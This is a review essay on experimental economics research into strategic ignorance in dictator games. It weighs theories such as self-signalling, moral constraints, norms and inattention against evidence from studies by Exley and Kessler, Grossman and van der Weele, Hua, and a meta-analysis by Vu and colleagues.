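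This theory is open to doubt because people may not come to hold such a lenient norm sincerely. Spiekermann's earlier paper describes evidence that beliefs about norms are biased towards self-interest. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, a proposer could offer to split ten dollars equally, to keep eight, or to let a coin decide between the two. The coin toss resembles moral wiggle room because it makes an unfair split possible rather than certain. 81% of the proposers, who stood to gain from the coin, called it fair, compared with 51% of the receivers, who stood to lose. The gap suggests that some proposers accepted the norm because it suited them. But about half of the receivers accepted it too, so the lenient view cannot be entirely self-serving.

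Spiekermann also maintains that people have obligations of inquiry. He considers it uncontroversial that if evidence is easy to get and would let a well-meaning person act better, they ought to get it. So on his view, an ignorant dictator may be sincerely complying with a norm that is too undemanding.

### Protection from one's later self

Some people may stay ignorant because they distrust their later selves, like a diner who would rather not know the calories in a slice of cake. Grossman and van der Weele cite work by Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) on people whose preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning that what they want today for tomorrow differs from what they will want tomorrow.

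Suppose that smoking a cigarette tomorrow would give a smoker 4 units of pleasure and, years later, do either 6 or 12 units of harm to their health, with equal odds. Today the smoker thinks the pleasure isn't worth the harm in either case. But tomorrow, when the pleasure is immediate, they will give the later harm only half its weight. If they don't know which figure is right, they will expect 9 units of harm, count it as 4.5, and not smoke. If they have learned that the harm is 6, they will count it as 3 and smoke. Today's smoker therefore does better not to find out, since half the time the answer would lead them to smoke, for a net harm of 2 units.

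In the dictator game, a dictator might fear that their later self will be more generous. Suppose a dictator has *w* = 0.1 now but knows that seeing the conflict table will raise it to 0.5 for long enough to make them choose B. By their present preferences, looking yields 6.0 on average and not looking yields 6.3, so looking is worth −0.3. That is the same as for the dictator with a dollar's worth of guilt, although this one feels none. The two behave the same way in the basic game, but they would differ if they could bind themselves to A before looking. A dictator who fears only a change of heart would then have no objection to looking, while one who would feel bad about the harm even on learning of it afterwards would still rather not know.

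A drawback of the self-control theory is that it doesn't specify which self will be the generous one. Rabin notes that a person who wants their later self to behave well may gather the relevant facts today, while they can still think about them fairly. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review of the experiments, Grossman and Hua (2025) mention two studies in which some people instead avoided information about payoffs to commit themselves to a prosocial choice. They call this kind of ignorance rare and fragile, since it often disappears after small changes to the framing or the incentives.

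### Ignorance without a motive

All of these theories assume that dictators have considerable foresight. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, point out that a dictator may also fail to click out of laziness, inattention or confusion. A generous person might hurry past the button without thinking about what it was for, then be pleased that they can take the larger payment without knowing that it hurts anyone. Their ignorance would look strategic even though they hadn't planned it. Grossman and Hua likewise think that inattention, limited working memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizeable share of ignorant choices, and note that these factors are hard to represent in standard economic models.

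Even the layout of the screen could produce a high ignorance rate. In Exley and Kessler's version of the game, participants have three options: take A, take B or reveal the payoffs. Someone who picks at random will stay ignorant two times in three. If the experimenter instead asks whether they want to see the payoffs before offering A and B, the same person will stay ignorant half the time.

Exley and Kessler therefore object to measuring strategic ignorance as the share of people who stay ignorant minus the share who choose selfishly when fully informed. This difference is about 17 percentage points in the 2007 data. It may be too high, because it can include generous people who weren't paying attention, or too low, because selfish people may also have a reason to avoid the information. For example, the dictator with *w* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2 takes A even when informed, but would pay ten cents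 not to know.

A better way to detect inattention is to remove the moral motive and see how much ignorance remains. In a self/self control, the decision-maker receives every payoff, so ignorance cannot serve as a moral excuse. If the dictator received both payments from the 2007 tables, A would pay $7 in one state and $11 in the other, and B would pay $10 and $6. Taking A without looking would yield $9 on average, and looking first would yield $10.50. Anyone who passes up the extra $1.50 has probably misunderstood the game or isn't thinking about it. But people may concentrate harder when all the money is their own, so the test may understate how inattentive they are as dictators.

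Exley and Kessler use a different control, in which two other participants receive the payments. This also removes the temptation to be selfish, but leaves a trade-off between two people, which some participants may want to avoid for its own sake.

The table below shows what each theory predicts for the 2007 payoffs. The last column compares people in the conflict state who chose to look with those who had the information from the start. Wholly selfish people complicate this comparison because they have nothing to gain or lose by looking. The more of them who look out of curiosity, the less generous the people who looked will be as a group. The entries assume that few of them look, except in the inattention theory, where looking is unrelated to a person's preferences.

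| Theory | Would people pay to stay ignorant? | Self/self control | Generosity of people who chose to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes matter | No | Everyone looks | Higher, because selfish people have no reason to look |
| Moral constraint | Yes, up to fifty cents | Everyone looks | Higher, because people who share only to avoid guilt stay ignorant |
| Self-signalling | Yes, some of those with low but positive altruism | Everyone looks | Higher if looking has a price; uncertain if it is free, because curious selfish people may look too |
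| Norms | Subjective compliers would; objective compliers would pay to look | Everyone looks | Higher, because objective compliers look and subjective compliers don't |
| Self-control | Yes, unless they can bind themselves to A first | Everyone looks, since both selves want the larger payment | Higher, because people who fear their own generosity stay ignorant |
| Inattention, confusion or laziness | No | Many stay ignorant | About the same, unless attentive people are also more generous |

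## Which explanation does the evidence support?

Inattention is the first explanation to check, because the other theories need to explain only the ignorance that it doesn't. Exley and Kessler removed the moral motive for ignorance and counted how many people still didn't look at the information. Their six experiments had 6,421 participants in total. Five ran online on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and one ran in a laboratory with 222 students at the University of Pennsylvania.

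### Ignorance with nothing to excuse

In every experiment, some participants played the 2007 hidden-information game for themselves and a stranger. Others played for two strangers, one of whom received the dictator's money, so participants who wanted to seem fair could reveal the payoff table and pick the fair option without losing money. Exley and Kessler attribute only the ignorance that disappears in this second version to image concerns.

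| Study | Dictator's pay from A or B | Ignorance rate in the dictator game | Fall when a stranger gets the dictator's money | Share attributed to image concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, online | 60 or 50 cents | 67% | 13 points | 19% |
| 2, online | 60 or 50 cents | 72% | 17 points | 24% |
| 3, online | 60 or 50 cents | 65% | 14 points | 22% |
| 4, students | $6 or $5 | 62% | 21 points | 34% |
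| 5, online | 60 or 50 cents | 65% | 9 points | 14% |
| 6, online | $6 or $5 | 73% | 21 points | 29% |

The fall is statistically significant at the 1% level in every study except the fifth, where it is significant only at the 10% level. Most of the ignorance remains in all six studies. The criticized method, subtracting the share of selfish choices under full information, would have attributed 40 to 56% of the ignorance in the online studies to image concerns, roughly twice as much.

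A small part of the remaining ignorance seems to come from a dislike of choosing between two strangers, or of learning that no option is good for both. In two of the studies, Exley and Kessler also removed both problems by making A and B pay the first stranger the same amount, so people who looked could help the second stranger at no cost to the first. Ignorance fell only from 54% to 44%.

Only the fifth study included the self/self control, in which 192 participants received both payments themselves. They earned 90 cents on average if they took A without looking, and could earn $1.05 if they looked first. Yet 55% didn't look, compared with 65% in the dictator game and 56% when two strangers received the money. By this control, image concerns account for about 15% of the ignorance, close to the 14% from the control with two strangers.

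Exley and Kessler use the two controls to set bounds on how much of the ignorance image concerns explain. People may pay less attention when none of the money is theirs, which would add careless ignorance to the version with two strangers. Subtracting that version's rate would then make the estimate for image concerns too low. In the self/self version people may pay more attention than dictators do, so subtracting that rate would make the estimate too high. The true figure should lie between the two estimates, which are only a percentage point apart. Exley and Kessler call these bounds "very tight", but this ignores sampling error. With about 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap between the dictator game and the self/self control runs from about zero to 20 points. The fifth study alone is therefore compatible with image concerns explaining anywhere from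 almost none of the ignorance to 30% of it. The larger falls in the other studies make "almost none" unlikely.

### Confusion or habit?

It is odd that so many people passed up an average of fifteen cents that they could have earned with one click. Participants in Exley and Kessler's first study earned 50 cents for about five minutes, so fifteen cents was a minute and a half's pay. They were also able to read the tables. They had to answer comprehension questions correctly before playing, and 97% chose A when they saw the aligned table from the start.

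Habit may explain why people don't look, since optional information in ordinary life is often not worth the trouble, and people who do many short tasks for money may skip whatever they can. But the choices in the self/self control look more like careless clicking than a sensible habit misapplied. When B paid more in total, 31% of participants took A, and when A paid more, 70% did. If those who looked chose the better-paying option, those who didn't look must have split about evenly between A and B. A paid ten cents more on average, so anyone who had thought about it would have taken A even without looking.

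The screen layout also mattered. In the same study, when dictators could not choose A or B until they had said whether they wanted to see the payoffs, only 21% stayed ignorant. Exley and Kessler suggest that confusion, inattention and laziness could explain such an effect, although people may also feel worse about refusing information outright than about never asking for it.

Whether the remaining ignorance is confusion or habit makes little difference to the subtraction, so long as it is equally common in the dictator game. It would matter if the habit began as a way of avoiding moral demands. A shopper who has learned never to ask how a product was made might not ask even when nobody could be harmed, and the subtraction would then remove some ignorance that is really strategic. The even split between A and B is some evidence against this, because a person with such a habit would presumably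 still take the better-paying option.

### What the difference measures

Exley and Kessler attribute the difference between the versions to image concerns, but any reason for ignorance that depends on having one's own money at stake would contribute to it. When strangers receive all the money, a dictator under a moral constraint has no forbidden gain to protect and would look. A subjective complier would also look, as would a person who fears their own later generosity. The experiments are good evidence that some ignorance is self-serving, but they can't show which theory of self-serving ignorance is right.

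The difference may also include people who aren't avoiding anything. The dictator with *w* = 0.1 and no guilt has no use for the information in the 2007 game and may not bother to look. Suppose two strangers receive the money instead, and this person values each stranger's pay at a tenth of their own. Looking then raises the strangers' combined pay from $9.00 to $10.50 on average, which is worth fifteen cents to the person choosing. That person might well look in this version, and their ignorance in the dictator game would then be counted as an image concern.

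Exley and Kessler consider that the value of information may differ between the two versions, but they assume that it is worth at least as much to dictators as to people deciding for strangers. For mildly altruistic people, it is worth less to dictators. About a third of their dictators took A under full information, so there were enough such people to account for a good part of the difference in ignorance, or in principle all of it. In their 2021 working paper, Exley and Kessler wrote that image concerns explain "at most" 19 to 34% of the ignorance, and the qualifier "at most" seems right.

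### Paying not to know

Someone who is indifferent to information might not click a free button to get it, but they wouldn't pay to avoid it. Grossman and van der Weele tested this in Frankfurt. Dictators received €10 for choosing A and €6 for choosing B, and the recipient received €6 or €1 depending on the state. Every dictator had to click either "reveal", to learn the state, or "not reveal". In one treatment, choosing "not reveal" cost €0.50, and 12% of dictators paid it. This matches 4 out of 33 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 28%.

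At these payoffs, B costs the dictator four euros and brings the recipient five, so a dictator who cares only about outcomes could use the information only if *w* exceeded 0.8. The information was probably useless to most dictators, but that would not give them a reason to pay fifty cents to avoid it.

Payment doesn't rule out inattention, though. People who click without reading will sometimes click the button that costs money. If a quarter of the participants had picked one of the two buttons at random, about 12% would have paid by accident. That much random clicking seems unlikely in a laboratory session where everyone had taken two short quizzes about the game, but Exley and Kessler's results make it less implausible. It would help to know how many people pay for ignorance when there is no moral reason to.

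Serra Garcia and Szech (2019) compared ignorance about a donation with ignorance about one's own payment in an experiment they call the "envelope game". Participants choose between a sure payment and an envelope containing either a donation or nothing, and can open the envelope before choosing. Across a series of decisions, they receive different amounts for opening it or for leaving it closed. In the comparison treatments, the envelope may contain a payment for the participant instead of a donation. Careless clicking and dislike of effort should be about as common in both versions, so only the extra demand for ignorance in the donation version suggests moral avoidance.

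The Frankfurt participants also explained their choices in a questionnaire. Of the eleven who stayed ignorant when both buttons were free, three wrote that they didn't want a bad conscience and two that they wanted to avoid "having to be nice". The theories of strategic ignorance assume these motives, although people can make up reasons afterwards. Three other dictators had looked, found that A hurt the recipient, chosen it anyway and then falsely reported that they had been ignorant. They evidently thought that ignorance would look better, at least to the experimenters.

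### Looking after the decision

Grossman and van der Weele's other experiment, in Santa Barbara, used the same payoffs and almost the same instructions as the 2007 original. Some dictators could reveal which payoff table applied before choosing. Others had to enter a choice for each of the two tables before they could reveal which one applied. In the first group, 54% stayed ignorant, compared with 26% in the second (one-sided p = 0.013). Self-signalling theory predicts this result if most people are curious, whereas people who cared only about outcomes would be expected to show the opposite pattern.

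The change in timing may also have affected attention, so inattention could explain part of the fall from 54% to 26%. Dictators who had to enter a choice for each table could hardly overlook that there were two, and they could satisfy their curiosity with nothing left to decide. In their working paper, Exley and Kessler object that such a design changes the layout of the choice and the value of the information as well as the image at stake.

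A comparison within the second group is more informative about the remaining theories. Seventeen of these dictators had chosen A for both tables, so by looking they risked learning that they had just cost someone four dollars. Another fifteen had chosen B for the conflict state and A for the aligned state, so they had nothing unpleasant to discover. If people avoid information because it hurts to know about harm they have done, a larger share of the seventeen should have stayed ignorant. But the shares were almost equal, at five of the seventeen (29%) and four of the fifteen (27%). With so few people, this is only slight evidence, but it favours theories in which ignorance protects people at the moment of choice, whether from a rule, from an unflattering conclusion about themselves or from their own generosity.

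One result fits self-signalling less well. When dictators had to enter a choice for each table, 54% chose A, the selfish option, for the conflict state, compared with 9 of 26 (35%) of those who faced only the conflict table. If hidden information made people selfish only by giving them an excuse, requiring a choice for each table should have brought selfishness back to around 35%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), but there is no sign that removing the excuse made people more generous.

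Self-signalling also requires that ignorant selfishness look better than knowing selfishness. Recipients in Frankfurt did rate a dictator who took A in ignorance more favourably than one who took it knowing the harm, on a five-point scale from "very anti-social" to "very social", but a moral constraint would lead people to make the same distinction. Grossman and van der Weele concede that guilt or pity could produce their results without self-signalling, provided that a 50% chance of having harmed someone feels less than half as bad as being certain of it. A dictator with such feelings would expect to feel worse, on average, after looking than after taking A without looking.

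### People who chose to look

How often people share after choosing to look is also evidence. If ignorance were pure inattention, unrelated to generosity, those who looked would share about as often as people who had the information from the start. If less generous people are more likely to stay ignorant, those who look will be more generous than average and will share more often. Economists call this effect sorting.

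Sorting also makes it misleading to compare people who looked with people who didn't. Those who looked may share more because generous people are more likely to look, rather than because the information made them generous. To measure the effect of information, researchers have to compare everyone who had the option of ignorance with everyone who didn't. They can measure sorting by comparing people who chose to look with people who were informed without being given a choice.

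*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, makes the second comparison. People who chose to be informed were 7% more likely to act generously than those informed by default, according to an American Psychological Association summary carried by Neuroscience News. If that means seven percentage points, and 65% of people share when they have the information from the start, then 72% of those who choose to look share. On average, 40% of people in the meta-analysis stayed ignorant when they could. For the overall rate to be 65%, between 54 and 55% of them would have to be people who would have shared had they known. If the 7% is a relative increase instead, the proportion is higher. On these figures, the ignorant are somewhat less generous than other people, but more than half of them are not selfish in the ordinary sense.

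A rougher calculation from Exley and Kessler's tables suggests stronger sorting. People who don't look can't respond to the state they are in, so any difference between the states in how often dictators choose A must come from those who looked. In the five online studies, an average of 83% chose A in the aligned state and 55% in the conflict state. Only about 32% of dictators looked, so to produce this 28-point difference, the state must have changed the choices of nearly nine in ten of them. Among people given the information from the start, 97% chose A in the aligned state and 34% in the conflict state, so the state changed the choices of only 63%. The nine-in-ten estimate has a margin of error of about 20 points, but it suggests that the people who chose to look were considerably more generous than those given the information.

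Some of this sorting is unrelated to selfishness. In the three studies that allow the same calculation for choices between two strangers, the state changed the choices of about 90% of those who looked and 80% of those informed by default. People who make the effort to click probably also read the tables more carefully.

Sorting counts against the theory that ignorance is random, but it is weak evidence for a motive to avoid information, since dictators who will take A in any case have no reason to look. Sorting is stronger when dictators have to pay for the information. Grossman and van der Weele cite an experiment by Fong and Oberholzer-Gee in which dictators could buy information about whether a recipient was poor and disabled or a drug addict. Those who bought it gave more to disabled recipients than people who received the same information without asking. Self-signalling predicts this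 when looking has a price, but people who care only about outcomes would do the same, because they would buy the information only if they planned to use it.

### Norms and guilt

Spiekermann and Weiss's theory is hard to distinguish from the others, because a subjective complier behaves much like a person under a moral constraint. The two theories differ over whether people who avoid information are escaping an obligation they accept or following an undemanding norm in good conscience. The three people in Frankfurt who wanted to avoid a bad conscience sound more like they were escaping an obligation. The two who wanted to avoid "having to be nice" could have been doing either.

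If beliefs about norms matter, changing them should change whether people look at the payoffs. Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, tested this in a version of the 2007 game. Participants first guessed how many people in an earlier study had revealed the payoffs, with a bonus for accuracy. Some then learned the result of a study in which 10%, 30% or 70% of participants had stayed ignorant, while others learned no result. All then played as dictators.

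Participants were more likely to find out how their choices affected others after learning that most people do, and more likely to stay ignorant after learning that ignorance was common. Those who had expected at least half of the others to stay ignorant changed their behaviour only when they learned that just 10% had done so. Those who had expected most people to look adjusted their behaviour modestly but consistently to whatever figure they saw.

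This result supports a role for norms in general more than it supports Spiekermann and Weiss's theory. Their theory is about what a norm demands when harm is uncertain, whereas Hua's messages described what other people do. Self-signalling could also explain the result. If nine in ten people look, someone who doesn't look belongs to a small and probably selfish minority, so their ignorance is stronger evidence of selfishness than it would be if most people stayed ignorant.

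Hua also tested whether people persuade themselves that others stay ignorant too. Some participants knew they would be the dictator before they guessed how common ignorance was, while others found out afterward. If people distort their beliefs to prepare an excuse, those who already knew should have guessed higher. Hua found no evidence of this. Participants earned a bonus for accurate guesses, which might have discouraged distortion, but a separate trial without the bonus produced almost the same distribution of guesses. In pilot sessions, people typically guessed that only about 20% of others stayed ignorant, a belief that would give them little excuse for doing the same.

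The test has limits. Participants who didn't yet know their role still saw a mock-up of the decision screen before guessing, so they may have begun to imagine what they would do. Hua also acknowledges that too few people changed their behaviour to test properly whether they adjusted their beliefs afterwards to justify what they had done. The result counts against a crude kind of self-deception, in which people first convince themselves that nobody looks, but not against self-signalling, because the observing self in that theory draws correct conclusions from what the person did.

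Evidence for guilt comes from a wider range of countries. Molho and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) link prosocial behaviour to guilt in 20 countries. This makes it more plausible that a dictator would want to avoid the guilt of knowingly hurting someone. But people may feel guilty because they broke a rule or because they have seen something unflattering about themselves, so evidence of guilt fits a moral constraint and self-signalling equally well.

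### How much of the ignorance is strategic?

No experiment gives a clean estimate, but three rough estimates broadly agree. The one in the last row of the table is based on the choices of dictators who stayed ignorant in Exley and Kessler's online studies. About a quarter of them took B, giving up money without knowing whether this would help anyone, so they were not using ignorance to keep the larger payment. If they were clicking at random, about as many others clicking at random would have taken A. On that assumption, 36 of every 100 participants stayed ignorant and took A on purpose.

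| Evidence | Strategically ignorant, per 100 participants | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman and van der Weele: paying €0.50 for ignorance | 12 (95% interval 4 to 28) | Nobody paid by mistake; people who would pay only a smaller sum don't count |
| Exley and Kessler: fall in ignorance when a stranger gets the dictator's money | 9 to 21 | Nobody looks in the control merely because the information is more useful there |
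| Exley and Kessler: taking A on purpose without looking | At most 36 | Everyone who did so had a motive to avoid the information |

A reasonable estimate is that 10 to 20 people in 100 avoid the information because knowing would make it harder to take the money. In Exley and Kessler's online studies, where about two-thirds of dictators stayed ignorant, they would be between a seventh and a third of those who did. In experiments where about 40% stay ignorant, they would be between a quarter and a half. The second figure assumes that the amount of careless clicking varies between experiments, while the number of people with a motive to stay ignorant is roughly constant.

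The true share of people who are strategically ignorant could be below 10% if many of those who looked only in the control had no use for the information as dictators. It could be above 20% if some of the careless people would also avoid the information when paying attention. Depending on the study, 20 to 44% of the people who would look in the version with two strangers stay ignorant in the dictator game. If careless people would stay ignorant at the same rate when paying attention, the strategic share of the whole population could be as high as 44%. But only 21% of dictators stayed ignorant when the screen made them decide whether to look, so the upper part of that range applies, if at all, only where people can stay ignorant without explicitly choosing to.

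## How common is strategic ignorance, and what changes it?

A recipient who gets one dollar instead of five is equally badly off whether the dictator avoided the information on purpose or wasn't paying attention. Anyone who wants to reduce the harm therefore needs to know how common ignorance is overall, how much of it is strategic, and what leads more people to look.

### Two counts of the same literature

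*Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, combines 56 treatment effects from variations on Dana, Weber and Kuang's design. When participants could avoid the information, 40% did so on average, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone had it. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu puts the rates of altruistic choice at 55% when participants knew the consequences and 39% when they could remain ignorant.

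Vu's article also reports a gap of seven percentage points in generosity between people who chose to look and people informed by default. On these figures, about 45% of the people who stayed ignorant would have chosen altruistically if they had known. The higher rate of sharing in Exley and Kessler's experiments implies 54 to 55%.

The 2007 experiment had a typical ignorance rate (44%), but generosity fell by 37 points, more than twice the average. In Feiler's study it fell by seven points, less than half the average. *Reluctant altruism* (Vu and Molho, 2025) reports that Molho and colleagues put 7,978 people in 20 countries through both treatments and found a fall of 20 points. The 2007 experiment is therefore a good guide to how many people stay ignorant, but it exaggerates how much recipients lose as a result.

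Grossman and Hua considered only the published articles in the meta-analysis that used the original game, and obtained the ignorance rate and sample size for 14 of them. The rates ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%, and were above one third in 11 of the 14. Altogether, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) did not look.

The two summaries differ partly because they cover different experiments. The meta-analysis includes variations on the game, while Grossman and Hua dropped a study that Vu and colleagues had listed under the original game, because it doesn't seem to have used that game. Grossman and Hua also counted only the dictators in Exley and Kessler's experiments whose own money was at stake. The weighting may also matter. Adding all the participants together gives most weight to the largest samples, such as Exley and Kessler's, in which about two-thirds stayed ignorant. A meta-analysis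 usually weights large and small studies more equally.

The difference of four or five points is small next to the range from 16% to 73%. The numbers of observations also make the averages look more certain than they are. The 33,603 decisions in the meta-analysis came from 6,531 people, who made about five each, so the decisions are not independent. The sampling error in Grossman and Hua's pooled rate is less than two points either way, but that applies only to the average of their 14 studies. A new experiment could easily find that a quarter or two-thirds of its participants stay ignorant, depending on its design.

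### Defaults, screens and wording

The default has the largest measured effect on how many people stay ignorant. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Grossman (2014) varied what dictators had to do to avoid information. In the usual design, dictators don't see the payoffs unless they click to reveal them, and 45% stayed ignorant. When they had to click either to see the payoffs or to stay ignorant, 25% chose ignorance. When they would see the payoffs unless they clicked to avoid them, only 3% chose ignorance.

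Carelessness alone could produce these three numbers. Suppose 3% of people always want to be ignorant, 55% always want to look, and the other 42% do whatever takes no thought. If ignorance is the default, the careless people stay ignorant along with the 3%, for a total of 45%. If information is the default, only the 3% are ignorant. If everyone has to click something and the careless people click at random, half of them stay ignorant, for a total of 24%, almost exactly what Grossman found.

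Grossman instead thinks that people use ignorance to avoid a difficult moral choice if they can do so by doing nothing, but that having to ask for ignorance reveals it as an excuse. The working-paper version of *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* has some evidence for this. As in Grossman and van der Weele's Santa Barbara experiment, most dictators who had already entered a choice for each state then chose to find out which state applied, although the default was not to. The same doubt applies here, since entering two choices may have made careless people pay attention.

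Even the number of screens used to present a choice can affect how many people stay ignorant. In *Unwillingly informed*, Grossman, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared a single screen, on which dictators could take A, take B or reveal the payoffs, with a version that put the choice to reveal on one screen and the choice between A and B on the next. The two-screen version cut the ignorance rate by more than half. Hua, who used results from this experiment as messages to participants, rounds the rates to 70% with one screen and 30% with two. But Grossman and Hua report that the rates were nearly identical with one screen and two in Grossman's 2014 experiment. It is still unclear whether separate screens work by drawing attention to the information, by changing the effort involved or in some other way.

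| Experiment | What dictators had to do | Ignorance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman | Click to be informed | 45% |
| Grossman | Click either to be informed or to stay ignorant | 25% |
| Grossman | Click to stay ignorant | 3% |
| Grossman, Hua and colleagues | Take A, take B or reveal, on one screen | About 70% |
| Grossman, Hua and colleagues | Deal with revealing on a screen of its own | About 30% |
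| Exley and Kessler | Take A, take B or reveal, on one screen | 65% |
| Exley and Kessler | Say whether they want to see the payoffs before choosing | 21% |
| Larson and Capra | Open one of two folders | 53% |

Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments, because the experiments also differ in their participants and stakes. Larson and Capra's result stands out because about half the dictators stayed ignorant even though they had to act to do so. But fewer than 20 dictators faced the two folders, so the true rate could be as low as 30%.

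Changes to an experiment's wording or interface can also affect how many people choose ignorance. In pilot studies mentioned in the research plan for *Unwillingly informed: Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), such changes moved the share from almost negligible to a majority. The 40% figure should therefore not be treated as a fixed fact about people.

### The price of looking and the price of fairness

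A small payment can persuade most people who stay ignorant to look at the information. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022) report that small payments reduced ignorance by more than 30 percentage points in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, the published version of their work on the envelope game.

In their 2019 working paper, some participants were also willing to pay to stay ignorant, and did so more than the comparison treatments would predict from careless clicking. Demand for ignorance fell by about 50% when staying ignorant went from earning people a little money to costing them a little. This suggests that many people find ignorance mildly convenient but only some value it enough to pay for it, which fits the evidence that strategic avoiders are a minority of those who stay ignorant.

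In an experiment reported in *Inconvenient Truths* (van der Weele, 2014), ignorance and selfish choices became more common as the cost of the fair option to the decision-maker rose. The experiment also varied how much the fair option benefited the other person, but this had little effect.

This asymmetry is hard to explain if people care only about outcomes. Suppose that in the conflict state option B costs the dictator *k* and brings the recipient an extra *b*. A dictator who values the recipient's pay at *w* times their own will choose B if *wb* exceeds *k*, so doubling *b* should do as much as halving *k* to make the information useful.

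Rabin's rule-follower, by contrast, puts no value on *b*. Looking makes them give up *k* half the time, so it costs them *k*/2 on average, however much the recipient gains. Van der Weele's pattern seems to fit this model better, although a general tendency to ignore the size of other people's gains would also explain it.

People also seem to avoid information more when the selfish option is unlikely to hurt anyone. Grossman and Hua cite a 2014 paper by Feiler as evidence. Several theories predict this, because when harm is unlikely, the information is less useful to someone who cares about the recipient, and someone who follows a rule is already permitted to choose the selfish option.

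### Too little time to find out

People outside the laboratory often have to choose in a hurry. In *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!*, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2022) had 212 students in Heidelberg and Hamburg choose between taking €8, which left another participant with €2, and taking €5, which gave the other participant €5 too. Question marks hid the other participant's payments, but students could click a button to reveal them. With no time limit, 42% stayed ignorant. Among students who would lose €1 of their fee if they took longer than eight seconds, 74% stayed ignorant.

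Selfish choices rose as well, from 66% without the limit to 87% with it. To check whether haste alone makes people selfish, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse showed another 190 students all the payments from the start. Of these students, 53% took the €8 without a time limit and 59% took it with a five-second limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hiding the payments therefore raised the share of selfish choices by 13 percentage points without the limit and by 28 points with it.

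In a follow-up experiment, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse hid the decision-makers' own payments and showed them the other person's. Time pressure still made people more likely to leave the payments hidden. Nobody needs an excuse for not knowing their own earnings, so this result counts against the explanation the researchers had expected, which was that a time limit gives people a better excuse because "I couldn't find out" sounds better than "I didn't want to know".

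Jarke-Neuert and Lohse conclude that people in a hurry avoid information that might present them with a conflict they have no time to resolve. People might instead be saving the time it takes to click to reveal it, but the researchers doubt that this is the full explanation. Those who looked under time pressure most often clicked after about two seconds, which left them six seconds to decide. Under either explanation, people need not be trying to escape a moral demand, so time pressure may increase ignorance without increasing strategic ignorance.

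### What others do, and what others tell you

Evidence is mixed on whether telling people about social norms reduces strategic ignorance. Hua found that people are more likely to look at how their choices affect others after learning that most people do, but Serra-Garcia and Szech found that messages about social norms did not significantly change the demand for ignorance. The two results may be compatible, since people learn little from a message they already believe, and most participants in Hua's pilot sessions already expected others to look.

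Asking people what others do may reduce ignorance more than telling them. Hua found much less ignorance among participants who first predicted how many others would look than in earlier experiments that did not ask for a prediction, even when the participants received no message afterwards. Hua describes the comparison as exploratory because people were not randomly assigned to the different experiments. Hua's participants also saw a mock-up screen first, which may have made them more attentive.

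Another person may also supply the information uninvited. Lind, Nyborg and Pauls (2019) tested a version of the game in which the recipient was a charity and a third party could do this. Without the third party, 78% of dictators looked for themselves, and with one, 94% did, according to *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision*. The increase seems to show that people give up on ignorance when they might not be able to keep it, but the third party had little ignorance to remove because most dictators already looked without one.

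Grossman, Hua and colleagues set out to test the same idea where more people were ignorant at the start. Knowing about the potential informer did not change how many dictators looked, but what the informer told them did change their choices. In the single-screen version, dictators learned about the informer only after deciding whether to look. Almost half avoided the information and then had it forced on them. Most of these dictators revised their choice to benefit the recipient, even at a cost to themselves. According to the research plan, their original choice stayed filled in, so they could have kept it by pressing "OK".

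Many people who don't look at how their choices affect others behave well when somebody shows them, which is one of the more encouraging results in the literature. It doesn't tell us much about why they hadn't looked, because a careless but generous dictator would revise their choice, and so would someone who had avoided looking so as not to feel obliged to be generous. Only people who would have been selfish anyway have no reason to change.

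Outside an experiment, people can often choose who informs them. Soraperra and colleagues (2023) created a market in which advisers who knew the ethical consequences of a decision competed for clients. About a quarter of decision-makers did not want this information and sought out advisers who would withhold it. As a result, the presence of informed advisers had no substantial effect on ignorance or generosity. Advisers may withhold information without being cynical. In an experiment by Mol and colleagues, described by Grossman and Hua, some third parties went along with a dictator's wish not to know, although most followed their own preference about whether to pass the information on.

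### Experiments that found little or nothing

Lind and colleagues did not replicate the original finding. Only 22% of their dictators stayed ignorant with no third party present, and the share who chose selfishly did not differ significantly from the share under full information. Their design closely followed the 2007 one, apart from the charity and a separate screen for the decision whether to look.

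The separate screen may be part of the reason, since it mattered so much in *Unwillingly informed*. The charity is a less likely explanation, because Grossman and Hua list successful replications in which the money went to charity, and Serra-Garcia and Szech found plenty of avoidance with donations. Grossman and Hua, who classify the result as unexplained, note that the participants were Norwegian, but one sample can't show whether Norwegians are unusual.

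The experiment in *Unwillingly informed* succeeded after an earlier attempt failed. In 2022, the researchers ran the full-information and hidden-information treatments online with 116 pairs, copying Lind and colleagues' separate screen. Selfish choices were more common when the information was hidden, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.148). According to the research plan, dropouts may have contributed to this result, since about half of the recruits left before the experiment began.

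The study was also too small to show much either way. It had 55 pairs with full information and 61 with hidden information, and about 30 of the latter would have been in the conflict state. If the true effect were the 15.6 points that Vu and colleagues found on average, an experiment of this size would detect it only about three times in ten.

The team's next design changes affect how to interpret the published ignorance rates. The main question was how informers affect people who avoid information, so the experiment needed many such people. The researchers put everything back on one screen, avoided drawing attention to the decision about looking, and kept the instructions short enough that understanding them would take a little effort. They also added attention checks and planned to exclude the 2022 data from the analysis.

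The researchers announced all of this in advance, and it was reasonable for their purpose. But the 70% shows how high ignorance can go in a setting that favours it, not how common it usually is. If other researchers have adjusted their designs in pilot studies without reporting it, the pooled averages will be too high for the same reason. A count of published articles would also miss abandoned studies.

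Grossman and Hua list further null results from a donation experiment by She and Sanfey and from two studies of trust. One of the trust studies, by van der Weele and colleagues, used a trust game with a timer and did not test ignorance.

Some attempts to make the moral stakes more obvious have also failed. Grossman and Hua report that neither describing the game in terms of corruption nor encouraging empathy with the recipient reduced information avoidance, although other moral and institutional framings had an effect. It is hard to predict which framings will work.

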